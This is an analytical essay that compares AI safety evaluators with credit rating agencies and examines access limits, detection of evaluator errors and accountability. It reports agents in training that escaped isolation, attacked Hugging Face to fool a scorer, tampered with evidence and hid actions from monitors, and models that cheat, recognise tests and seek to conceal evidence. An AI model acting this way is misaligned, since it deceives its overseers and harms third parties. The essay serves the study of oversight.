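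| Redactions OpenAI may ask for | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which statements OpenAI declined to confirm | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the work is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Within those limits, Apollo can examine training data, the rewards models received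 and versions saved partway through training. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it could look bad.

That promise is hard to enforce. Nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential, so OpenAI could object to a damaging passage on legitimate grounds, and an outsider could not tell whether it would have objected to a flattering one. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affected its conclusions is more useful because Apollo can exercise it without proving OpenAI's motive.

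Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a system for monitoring models was switched off for a week. If Apollo's agreed access included the logs, it could look for the gap there and report it. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but readers might not learn that the missing information concerned a monitor.

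The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and financial auditors also ask managers to confirm things in writing. But auditors can usually ask for the ledger too, while Apollo has no right to see every log.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce can therefore appeal to people other than the staff it is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, so the public depends on the committee's willingness to act.

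METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. In a footnote that Mother Jones quotes, OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than the assessment METR proposed in October. METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Goodfire has published the vaguest terms, promising "deep access" to models and systems. It has less need for formal rights against OpenAI because it is mainly helping the company's own researchers.

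OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols. Cooling-off rules generally make people wait before they move between a watchdog and the company it watches. Research on rating agencies gives a good reason for such rules. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared ratings by credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated with other agencies' ratings, and found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs.

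The temptation to write a favorable report in the hope of a job may be stronger in AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the people doing similar work. A waiting period delays that reward but does not remove it, and a long one would make it harder for evaluators to hire developers' former staff.

### Altman's promise and the critics

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised broader access on 12 September 2026, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

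Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, compared the assessors' terms with what an employee can do. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

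OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list and had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking key safety claims.

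OpenAI's defence is partly right, because an evaluator studying one question doesn't need every message in a company of thousands, and a person who can read everything is a security risk. But evaluators rarely know in advance which material will matter. If OpenAI chooses which people and models they can access, an honest evaluator might answer the agreed question correctly and never hear about a problem that an employee would have raised in casual conversation.

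Mowshowitz thinks people should be pleased the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but he also thinks it doesn't fulfil Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge when it presented the pilot as a way of keeping its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement that six technology companies signed in September. He worries that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker of the two commitments.

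Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argues that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted less than that in a pilot with OpenAI, which it described as an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". If that report is accurate, Apollo announced the pilot hoping for more than OpenAI thought it had agreed to.

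Apollo could have refused the terms, but OpenAI had three other assessors, and Apollo would have lost the chance to study unreleased models. Three of Apollo's earlier studies were joint work with OpenAI. Mortgage banks put roughly the same pressure on rating agencies, but they used it to get better grades, while OpenAI has, at least openly, used it to narrow Apollo's work.

### The October dismissals

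In October 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the assessors, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

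OpenAI disputed their account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If OpenAI's policies treat most technical details as sensitive, telling an evaluator more than the contract allows is itself a violation. The dispute would then be about whether the rules were reasonable and whether OpenAI applied them evenly. The public statements don't include what the three shared or with whom, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

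The effect on other employees matters whether or not the dismissals were justified. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious grievance, and his evidence is secondhand. But even employees who agree with the dismissals might become more careful about what they say to an assessor, and an assessor can't easily tell when an employee has decided not to approach them.

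Rating analysts faced less of this problem because most of what they needed was in loan files and financial accounts. To find out whether engineers ignored a warning about a model, someone has to ask the engineers. After the pilot was announced, Korbak said embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, and he called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise".

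### What limits a developer's power

Anyone can test a model that a developer has released to the public. OpenAI published excerpts from its contract terms in 2025. One requires a tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, but another exempts noncommercial research that uses only the generally available version. METR could therefore buy access to a released model at the public price, test it and publish the results without asking anyone, unless it had agreed otherwise in another contract.

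Another clause in the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, unless it is a trade secret. Under such a clause, a developer can't keep ordinary information confidential forever, but it may have replaced the model several times before the two years are up.

Evaluators can test released models without an invitation, much as rating agencies can issue unsolicited ratings of corporate bonds. These tests can reveal that a public model deceives its users or helps with an attack, but they show little about what happens before release, when Apollo thinks some of the worst dangers arise. In its view, the problems behind the Hugging Face attack appeared much earlier in development, and tests of a finished model could not have caught them. A developer can also restrict its most capable version to a few customers, so the public cannot test the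 version that worries people most.

Publicity limits developers too. METR is well known, and if OpenAI dropped it after a harsh report, journalists would ask why. NPR's reporters and Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, both compared the pilot's terms with Altman's promise soon after the announcement. A bank that dropped an agency in 2006 faced no such questions, because few people outside the business knew which agencies it had asked. But publicity seems to work better against an outright refusal to be evaluated than against an evaluation with a narrow scope. OpenAI signed up outside assessors after the dismissals drew attention, though later criticism had not obviously widened their access by early December.

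Having few developers can also help evaluators, because the companies are easy to compare. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, so OpenAI has to explain why its own terms are narrower. That pressure would disappear if Anthropic gave evaluators less access. It is also weak against a developer that has never made a promise or cares little about its reputation among people who follow AI safety.

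Evaluators could gain more power by refusing the same terms together. Each assessor in OpenAI's pilot negotiated separately and got different terms, so one that held out for better access risked the others going ahead without it. The rating agencies had a similar problem until 2008, when Cuomo persuaded all three to charge for preliminary reviews, so none had to go first. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators, already publishes the standard for minimum operating conditions that Transluce is using in its pilot. Evaluators would have much more leverage if they agreed not to work below that standard, but they would also have to turn down partial access that might have let them find a problem.

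## Can outsiders tell that an evaluation was wrong, and how soon?

An evaluator that wins good terms from a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion. How much it fears for its reputation depends partly on two variables in the inequality for an honest rater. The first, q, is the chance that people notice an error and trace it to the rater. The second, d, is the discount factor for delay. Both were fairly high for corporate bond ratings and low for mortgage ratings during the boom.

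### How investors check a credit rating

A default is a definite event with a public date. The borrower misses a payment, files for bankruptcy or makes its lenders accept less than it owes. Ratings are also public, so anyone can check them against defaults. The usual method is to take every company that had a given grade on 1 January of some year, count how many defaulted within one, five or ten years, and average the results over many starting years. If the agency is doing its job, defaults become more common with each step down the scale, and the rate for each grade stays roughly stable over the decades.

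Comparing actual defaults with the rate a rating implies works best in the middle of the scale. Moody's benchmark for Baa1 is an expected loss of about 0.6% over five years. If investors lose half their money in a default, that implies a default rate of about 1.2%, so 1,000 such bonds should produce about 12 defaults. If the agency's ratings were too generous, there might be 24, and investors would notice.

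The triple-A benchmark is 0.0016%, which on the same assumption means one default in about 31,000 bonds. If an agency understated this risk tenfold, there would still be a 73% chance of no defaults among 1,000 triple-A bonds. Investors therefore can't check the top grade directly. They trust it largely because the grades below it have proved accurate.

Corporate defaults cluster in recessions, but recessions come every few years and hit some industries harder than others. A record covering several decades contains enough bad years to show how each grade performs in them.

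### Many mortgage securities, one housing market

Subprime mortgage securities had existed in large numbers for only about a decade when the market collapsed, and house prices had risen for nearly all of that time. Moody's had rated tens of thousands of tranches by then, which looks like a very large sample. But they all depended on the same housing market. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they give about as much information on the average default rate as this many independent outcomes:

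n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the outcomes of 1,000 tranches have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 10 independent tranches. A million tranches would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent tranches can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. The agencies lacked data from years in which house prices fell.

Suppose a national fall in house prices begins, on average, one year in thirty. An agency that ignored the possibility would still have an 82% chance of getting through six years without one. Its record would then look as good as an agency's that had allowed for a fall and rated more strictly. When prices did fall, several years of errors came to light within months.

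Lenient mortgage ratings from 2004 looked sound at first because a homeowner who got into trouble could usually sell the house or refinance for more than the old loan. Such a delay lowers the penalty in today's money and gives the agency more time to profit from leniency. If leniency earns an agency an extra 10 a year and exposure would cost it 25, the agency loses money if it is exposed after two years, when it has earned 20, but profits if it is exposed after four, when it has earned 40. Meanwhile, a stricter rival loses market share and appears badly run, and its managers may be replaced before events prove them right.

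### What would show that an AI evaluator was wrong?

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a default. They usually publish a judgement with no probability attached and no date by which to check it, such as METR's view that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Some kinds of evaluator error are also much easier to see than others.

An evaluation might miss a dangerous ability. Outsiders learn of this only if somebody gets the model to show the ability, and an evaluator's conclusion may be too uncertain for any later result to contradict. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and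 more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said none of these was a robust measurement.

METR was right to say so, but no future measurement could prove that statement wrong. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, METR also said that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment could be wrong, but OpenAI's own researchers would probably be the first to notice, and they might have no reason to announce it.

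Failed safeguards are easier to see. A jailbreak is a way of making a model help with something its developer forbids, and anyone who finds one can demonstrate it. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports that OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many forbidden requests. An attacker using it could complete 83% of a set of hacking tasks if nothing blocked the answers, 10% against the first version of the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. But stopping this attack was poor evidence that the safeguards would stop others. The UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expects further testing to find more.

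A broken safeguard discredits an evaluator only if the evaluator had vouched for it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not test the final version of the previous model's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they worked. If they had failed, the institute would not have been discredited, because it had given no verdict on them.

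Safeguards inside a company are much harder for outsiders to check. In a trial between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared ten weeks after the work ended. If the monitoring failed again, readers of the summary would struggle to tell whether the evaluators had missed the cause or OpenAI hadn't fixed it.

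The evaluator may also have answered its question correctly while the harm came from something nobody asked about. Ratings have this limit too, since a triple-A grade concerned repayment, and an investor who had to sell a triple-A tranche in a panic could lose money even if it later repaid in full. But almost all bond buyers want to know about repayment, whereas an AI model can cause harm in many ways and an evaluator might study one or two. After a disaster, the public may blame an evaluator that was never asked about the danger and overlook one that did careless work on its own question.

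### Why nobody finds out about a false alarm

Outsiders can tell when a rating agency has been too harsh. A low grade raises a company's interest costs but rarely stops it from selling bonds, so default tables can show whether far fewer companies with that grade default than the grade implies.

An AI evaluator's warning is meant to make the developer add safeguards, limit who can use the model or delay its release. If the developer does so and nothing bad happens, outsiders can't tell from the lack of harm alone whether the warning was correct and the precautions worked, or the model was harmless all along.

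Suppose there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model causes a visible incident 20% of the time without extra safeguards and 1% of the time with them, and a safe model never causes one. An evaluator raises the alarm, the developer adds the safeguards, and a year passes without an incident. The chance that the model was dangerous falls from 50% to 49.7%. Without the safeguards, a year with no incident would have lowered it to about 44%. That would still have been weak evidence, but a few such models would start to show whether the evaluator was raising false alarms.

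Cyberattacks are a good example of why outsiders struggle to tell whether an evaluation was wrong. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the most capable models have so far been good for security on balance, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use the models' hacking abilities. Someone who thinks the danger was exaggerated could cite the same results as evidence that the restrictions were unnecessary.

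Models that anyone can download provide a partial test, since their developers can't restrict them after release. The UK institute and Irregular, a firm that specialises in testing models' hacking skills, estimate that one such model, GLM 5.2, falls between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four to seven months earlier. If such a model has a worrying ability and circulates for a year with little harm, past alarm about that ability starts to look excessive. But harm may also be low because defenders have had several months to repair their systems, perhaps in response to the alarm.

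An evaluator that cared only about its record would therefore do better to warn too often than too rarely. But evaluators also want to keep their access, which gives them a reason to warn less.

### What thirty clean passes prove

Suppose an evaluator has passed thirty models, and none has turned out to be dangerous. Assume for now that every dangerous model is eventually discovered. If a share f of the models the evaluator passes are dangerous, the chance of a clean record after n models is (1 − f)^n. For thirty models, that chance is 5% when f is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the clean record therefore shows only that f is below about 10%. By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3 ÷ n.

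The table gives the chance that evaluators of different quality would have a clean record.

| True failure rate | After 30 models | After 100 models | After 300 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 10% | 4% | Almost none | Almost none |

If a single false pass could mean a catastrophe, an evaluator that wrongly passes one model in a hundred is lax. It would still have about a 74% chance of a clean record after thirty models. If a donor initially thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be lax, with a 1% rate of false passes, or careful, with a 0.1% rate, thirty clean passes should raise the donor's estimate of the chance that it is careful to only 57%. A clean record would make the 1% rate implausible only after about 300 models, or thirty years at ten models a year.

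In practice, a lax evaluator would be even harder to detect, because many false passes would never come to light. If outsiders discover only one in ten, the evaluator's visible failure rate is 0.1%, and it has a 97% chance of having no known failures after thirty models.

The thirty results are not independent either. Evaluators use similar methods, and developers build successive models in similar ways, so one blind spot could affect every result, just as a national fall in house prices could affect many mortgage securities at once. In the extreme case, thirty passes that all depend on the same assumption count as one, and a single pass shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%.

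Outsiders may not see all of the results. In its early 2026 study of agents inside four developers, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That probably helped persuade them to take part, but a credit rating is useful mainly because it lets investors compare borrowers, which is also how they find out that an agency treats some borrowers more leniently.

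### When the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it instead recognises a test with probability a, behaves well whenever it does, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate f, testers see a rate of f × (1 − a). With a at 0.9, a model that misbehaves 10% of the time in real use does so in 1% of tests. Thirty clean results would then put no upper limit on the rate in real use, because they are compatible with a visible rate of up to 10%, and therefore with a real rate of up to 100%.

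Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by making tests more realistic. Four leading models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling one set of realistic coding tests from ordinary coding sessions. The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to state in its reasoning that it was taking a test. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it. METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, observed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment, so it isn't safe to assume that the model notices tests less often.

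Transluce found a similar change when it varied whom a model thought it was talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but in newer models "that's actually no longer visible". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Steinhardt objects that randomly sampling real conversations finds problems only after they have begun. Both points seem right, and Steinhardt's means that a better record of past failures may do little to prevent a new one.

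A model's ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to assign blame. If a model passes an evaluation and later does something terrible, the evaluator can say that the model behaved differently in the test. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this was true or an excuse for poor work.

### What the Hugging Face breach revealed about the evaluators

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It switched off some safeguards and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated, discovered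 a way to message one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier signs. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents in training began leaving notes for one another in mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

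OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, three months after its staff first noticed something. Outsiders would probably have waited much longer if the agents had harmed only OpenAI. The victim was another company with its own security team and reasons to speak publicly, so q was unusually high for this failure.

The breach is a limited test of the evaluators, because an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI's description of that model mentions no outside assessment. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which several evaluators had examined, also took part.

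| Evaluator | Earlier finding | How it compares with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network | Fits, though another model did most of the work |
| Irregular | Sol found unknown flaws in widely used software | Fits, since the agents exploited several unknown flaws |
| METR, report on early 2026 | Agents inside developers could plausibly run small operations without permission, but not highly robust ones | Roughly fits: agents organised for weeks, and OpenAI shut them down within days of tracing the attack |
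| METR, June 2026 | Sol's open cheating was a "reassuring sign" that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour | Doubtful |
| UK AI Security Institute and four private testing firms | Users could get around Sol's safeguards against misuse, until OpenAI fixed the methods they reported | Not tested, because the safeguards were off |

METR published its judgement on 26 June, the same day that agents took control of a server inside OpenAI that supplied them with software. METR reasoned that if OpenAI detected and reported cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, it would probably detect more serious tendencies too. It cited three good practices: OpenAI did not train models against their written reasoning, monitored its internal use of models, and told METR about incidents.

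The first practice held up well. The agents' reasoning was still readable in July, and investigators used it to work out what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI's monitoring worked less well. Alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. METR had reasonably assumed that detection would lead to a response, but this was too optimistic in this case.

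OpenAI also says that guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The agents ran without those systems, so the breach does not show that the monitoring METR praised would have failed where OpenAI used it. METR had written that nobody without deep access to internal systems could confirm whether models were learning to evade monitoring, a caveat that makes its judgement more honest but also harder to check.

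The developer's own assessment looks weaker. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that its testing suggested models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". In its report on the breach, OpenAI said that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The statements don't quite contradict each other, because hundreds of agents can succeed once without any one model being able to succeed reliably. But a reader of the system card would probably not have expected the breach.

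### Did anyone compare the verdicts with the outcome?

Epoch AI made a comparison the day after OpenAI's announcement, but only for hacking ability. It gathered results from the UK institute, Irregular and several benchmarks, and argued that they had led experts to expect that the models could carry out this kind of attack, although the details would have been hard to predict. It also noted a result from which the motive could almost have been predicted. When the UK institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, the model tried to get into the test infrastructure and set off a security alert. Epoch AI chose these results after it knew what had happened, so they look more predictive than they were, but they existed beforehand.

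No similar comparison seems to exist for METR's judgement that OpenAI would catch serious misbehaviour. METR was well placed to make one because it investigated the breach, but OpenAI defined the scope. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited the inquiry to the single week of the attack. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts it reviewed came from the final week. The agreed scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done but not fully assess whether its own reassurance in June had been justified.

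Even experts would have struggled to judge the evaluators from the public account. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post that she began with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident. She thought a few agents had escaped separately, perhaps leaving each other an occasional note, and had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. She then found more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were trying to disguise how they had obtained them. Someone relying on the early reports would have misidentified the misbehaviour, and might then have blamed the wrong evaluator for missing it.

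The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases METR saw were small, but Cotra points out that more extensive tampering would be harder to detect. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI models helping investigators analyse the transcripts. Rating agencies dealt with false loan applications, but the mortgages could not alter the record of a default.

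Other incidents that summer are even less useful for judging evaluators. Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents involving rogue agents, but nobody seems to have checked these against earlier outside assessments. Outsiders also can't be sure how many incidents there were. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI breach was unprecedented but couldn't know, because developers still report such incidents voluntarily. Default rates would be no use for checking credit ratings if borrowers could likewise choose whether to report their defaults.

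### Models that vanish and failures that keep coming

The breach began twelve days after METR's June report, a much shorter delay than mortgage investors faced. Some dangers would take longer to appear. A model might write software with a hidden weakness that nobody exploits for two years, or help someone with a weapon that takes a year to build. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 within a few months, so by then the model responsible would probably be several versions old. The developer could say it had fixed the problem long ago. The evaluator might be unable to repeat its test, and some of the staff who ran it would have left.

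A bond's terms stay the same until it matures, so an investor can still examine the contract after a default. An investigator can examine a withdrawn AI model only if the developer has kept a copy and agrees to share it. OpenAI moved the research model involved in the breach into restricted storage, so in principle outsiders could run it again with OpenAI's permission. METR wants investigations of serious incidents to normally let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

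Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. This would stop people relying on stale conclusions, but it might also help an evaluator avoid blame. If a finding lapses whenever the developer updates the model, almost any later failure will involve a version that the finding does not cover. Evaluators could address this by naming in advance the events that would count against a finding, including events after it lapses. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. These studies would be the closest equivalent to a default table, although they could more easily measure how well auditors had worked than whether they had been right.

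Evaluators can also expose themselves to being wrong by making dated predictions. At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keeping it going. But if companies tighten their security and no such operation appears, she could still have been right about the ability. Checking the prediction properly would take a controlled test, which a developer would have to allow.

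AI evaluators have one advantage over the agencies that rated mortgages in the boom, because small failures are common. METR's report on early 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or by fabricating results and covering their tracks. OpenAI also replays real conversations that users had with an older model and has the new model respond instead. On coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, about once in 400 tasks GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer. At that rate, 10,000 tasks should produce about 25 such failures. If the next model produced 50, the change would be obvious, whereas thirty models are too few to tell a careful evaluator from a lax one.

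Small failures help outsiders judge an evaluator only if they are connected to large ones, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence that they can be. METR had reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same set-up, and within weeks agents were breaking into another company to cheat. An evaluator that had ignored or excused the cheating would quickly have looked bad. In 2005, by contrast, an agency with lenient mortgage ratings had hardly any defaults to explain.

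Fewer small failures could mean that developers had solved the problem or that they could no longer detect it, much as a low default rate in 2005 could have meant careful lending or rising house prices. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI had reported to METR, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

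## Who would be left to punish an evaluator after a disaster?

Finding out that a rater was wrong deters nobody unless someone then penalizes the rater. The inequality for an honest rater represents this penalty with s, the share of its future income and standing that the rater loses, and m, the chance that the people able to impose the loss are still there. For the rating agencies, m was close to 1 after 2008. Their clients, the courts and the US government all survived, yet the agencies kept most of their business.

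### What the crisis cost the rating agencies

*How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable* (De Bruyne, 2015) reports the rating agencies' claim that one of them could collapse if investors stopped believing its ratings. By 2009, investors had about as much reason to stop believing the ratings as they are ever likely to have.

Moody's annual reports show what happened to its revenue.

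| Year | Moody's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2006 | $2.04 billion |
| 2007 | $2.26 billion |
| 2008 | $1.76 billion |
| 2009 | $1.80 billion |
| 2010 | $2.03 billion |
| 2011 | $2.28 billion |
| 2016 | $3.60 billion |

Moody's revenue fell 22% in 2008, mostly because banks stopped selling mortgage securities, which left it with fewer to rate. Customers were not punishing it for its mistakes: companies kept paying for corporate ratings, and by 2010 that business earned Moody's more than it had in 2007.

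S&P, Moody's and Fitch also kept their market. By the SEC's counts, they issued well over 90% of outstanding ratings both before the crisis and a decade later. The SEC had recognised ten agencies by 2011, but Coffee found that the newcomers mostly kept to niches, such as insurance companies or firms in their home countries. An agency needs a record of reliable ratings before issuers will hire it, but it can't build that record until they do. Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, argues that the lack of competition guaranteed each big agency a large market share however badly it performed.

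The three agencies also benefited from having failed together. An investor who had lost faith in Moody's could turn to S&P or Fitch, but they had made much the same mistake about house prices. Coffee notes that agencies tend to converge on a common rating, probably because an error they all make does no special damage to any one of them. Many investment rules also still required ratings. Although the agencies' top grades had just failed, the Federal Reserve required top grades from at least two of the major agencies when it began lending against asset-backed securities in 2009 to revive the market.

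When investors sued, the agencies argued that a rating is an opinion, much like a newspaper editorial, and that the First Amendment protects it. Few other businesses have this defence. According to Coffee, some American courts accepted the argument, but in 2009 a federal court in New York rejected it for a rating of a structured product sold to a limited group of investors, because the rating did not concern the general public. In 2012 an Australian court ruled against S&P after local councils had bought a triple-A product called Rembrandt and lost most of their money. De Bruyne notes that this was the first ruling to accept that an agency can owe a duty of care to investors with whom it has no contract.

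METR might find the free-speech defence more useful than the agencies did, since it publishes free reports on matters that concern the general public. A licensed verifier that gave one developer a confidential certificate would look more like the agencies in the New York case.

Congress tried to make the rating agencies easier to sue in 2010, but Bradshaw writes that two of its attempts to expand their liability were made ineffective almost immediately. That July, Congress repealed a rule that had protected agencies from being sued as experts when an issuer printed their rating in a prospectus. The agencies then refused to let issuers print their ratings. New sales of many asset-backed securities stalled because the SEC required ratings in their prospectuses. Within days, the SEC let issuers leave them out. Enforcing the requirement would have shut down a market the government was trying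 to revive.

The largest penalties came much later. In February 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017, Moody's paid about $864 million to settle similar claims. Neither admitted breaking the law. Moody's payment was just under a quarter of its 2016 revenue, for ratings that were about ten years old. Discounted at 10% a year, $864 million in 2017 was worth about $333 million in early 2007, or two months of revenue. Most managers who had earned bonuses in the boom had plenty of time to leave. Coffee considers clawing back their pay, but he thinks such a distant threat would not outweigh the immediate fear of being fired for losing market share.

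### Why Arthur Andersen's clients left

The collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001 embarrassed both its auditor and the credit rating agencies. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved Enron's accounts, and the agencies had kept its debt at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy. The agencies faced some hostile hearings and, in 2006, a mild law. Andersen, which had about 85,000 staff, stopped auditing public companies within nine months of the collapse.

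Scholl cites Andersen as a case in which reputational costs worked as economists expect. Andersen's clients could switch to any of four other large audit firms, none of which had approved Enron's accounts. They also had reason to switch quickly, since investors might doubt the accounts of any company that Andersen audited. A company rated by Moody's in 2009 had no better-regarded agency to hire and little fear that the Moody's name would count against it.

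The law contributed as much to Andersen's collapse as the market did. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice. Clients left much faster after that, because a convicted firm could not audit public companies. A year earlier, Andersen had paid $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, another company with false accounts, and had kept most of its clients. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's Enron conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

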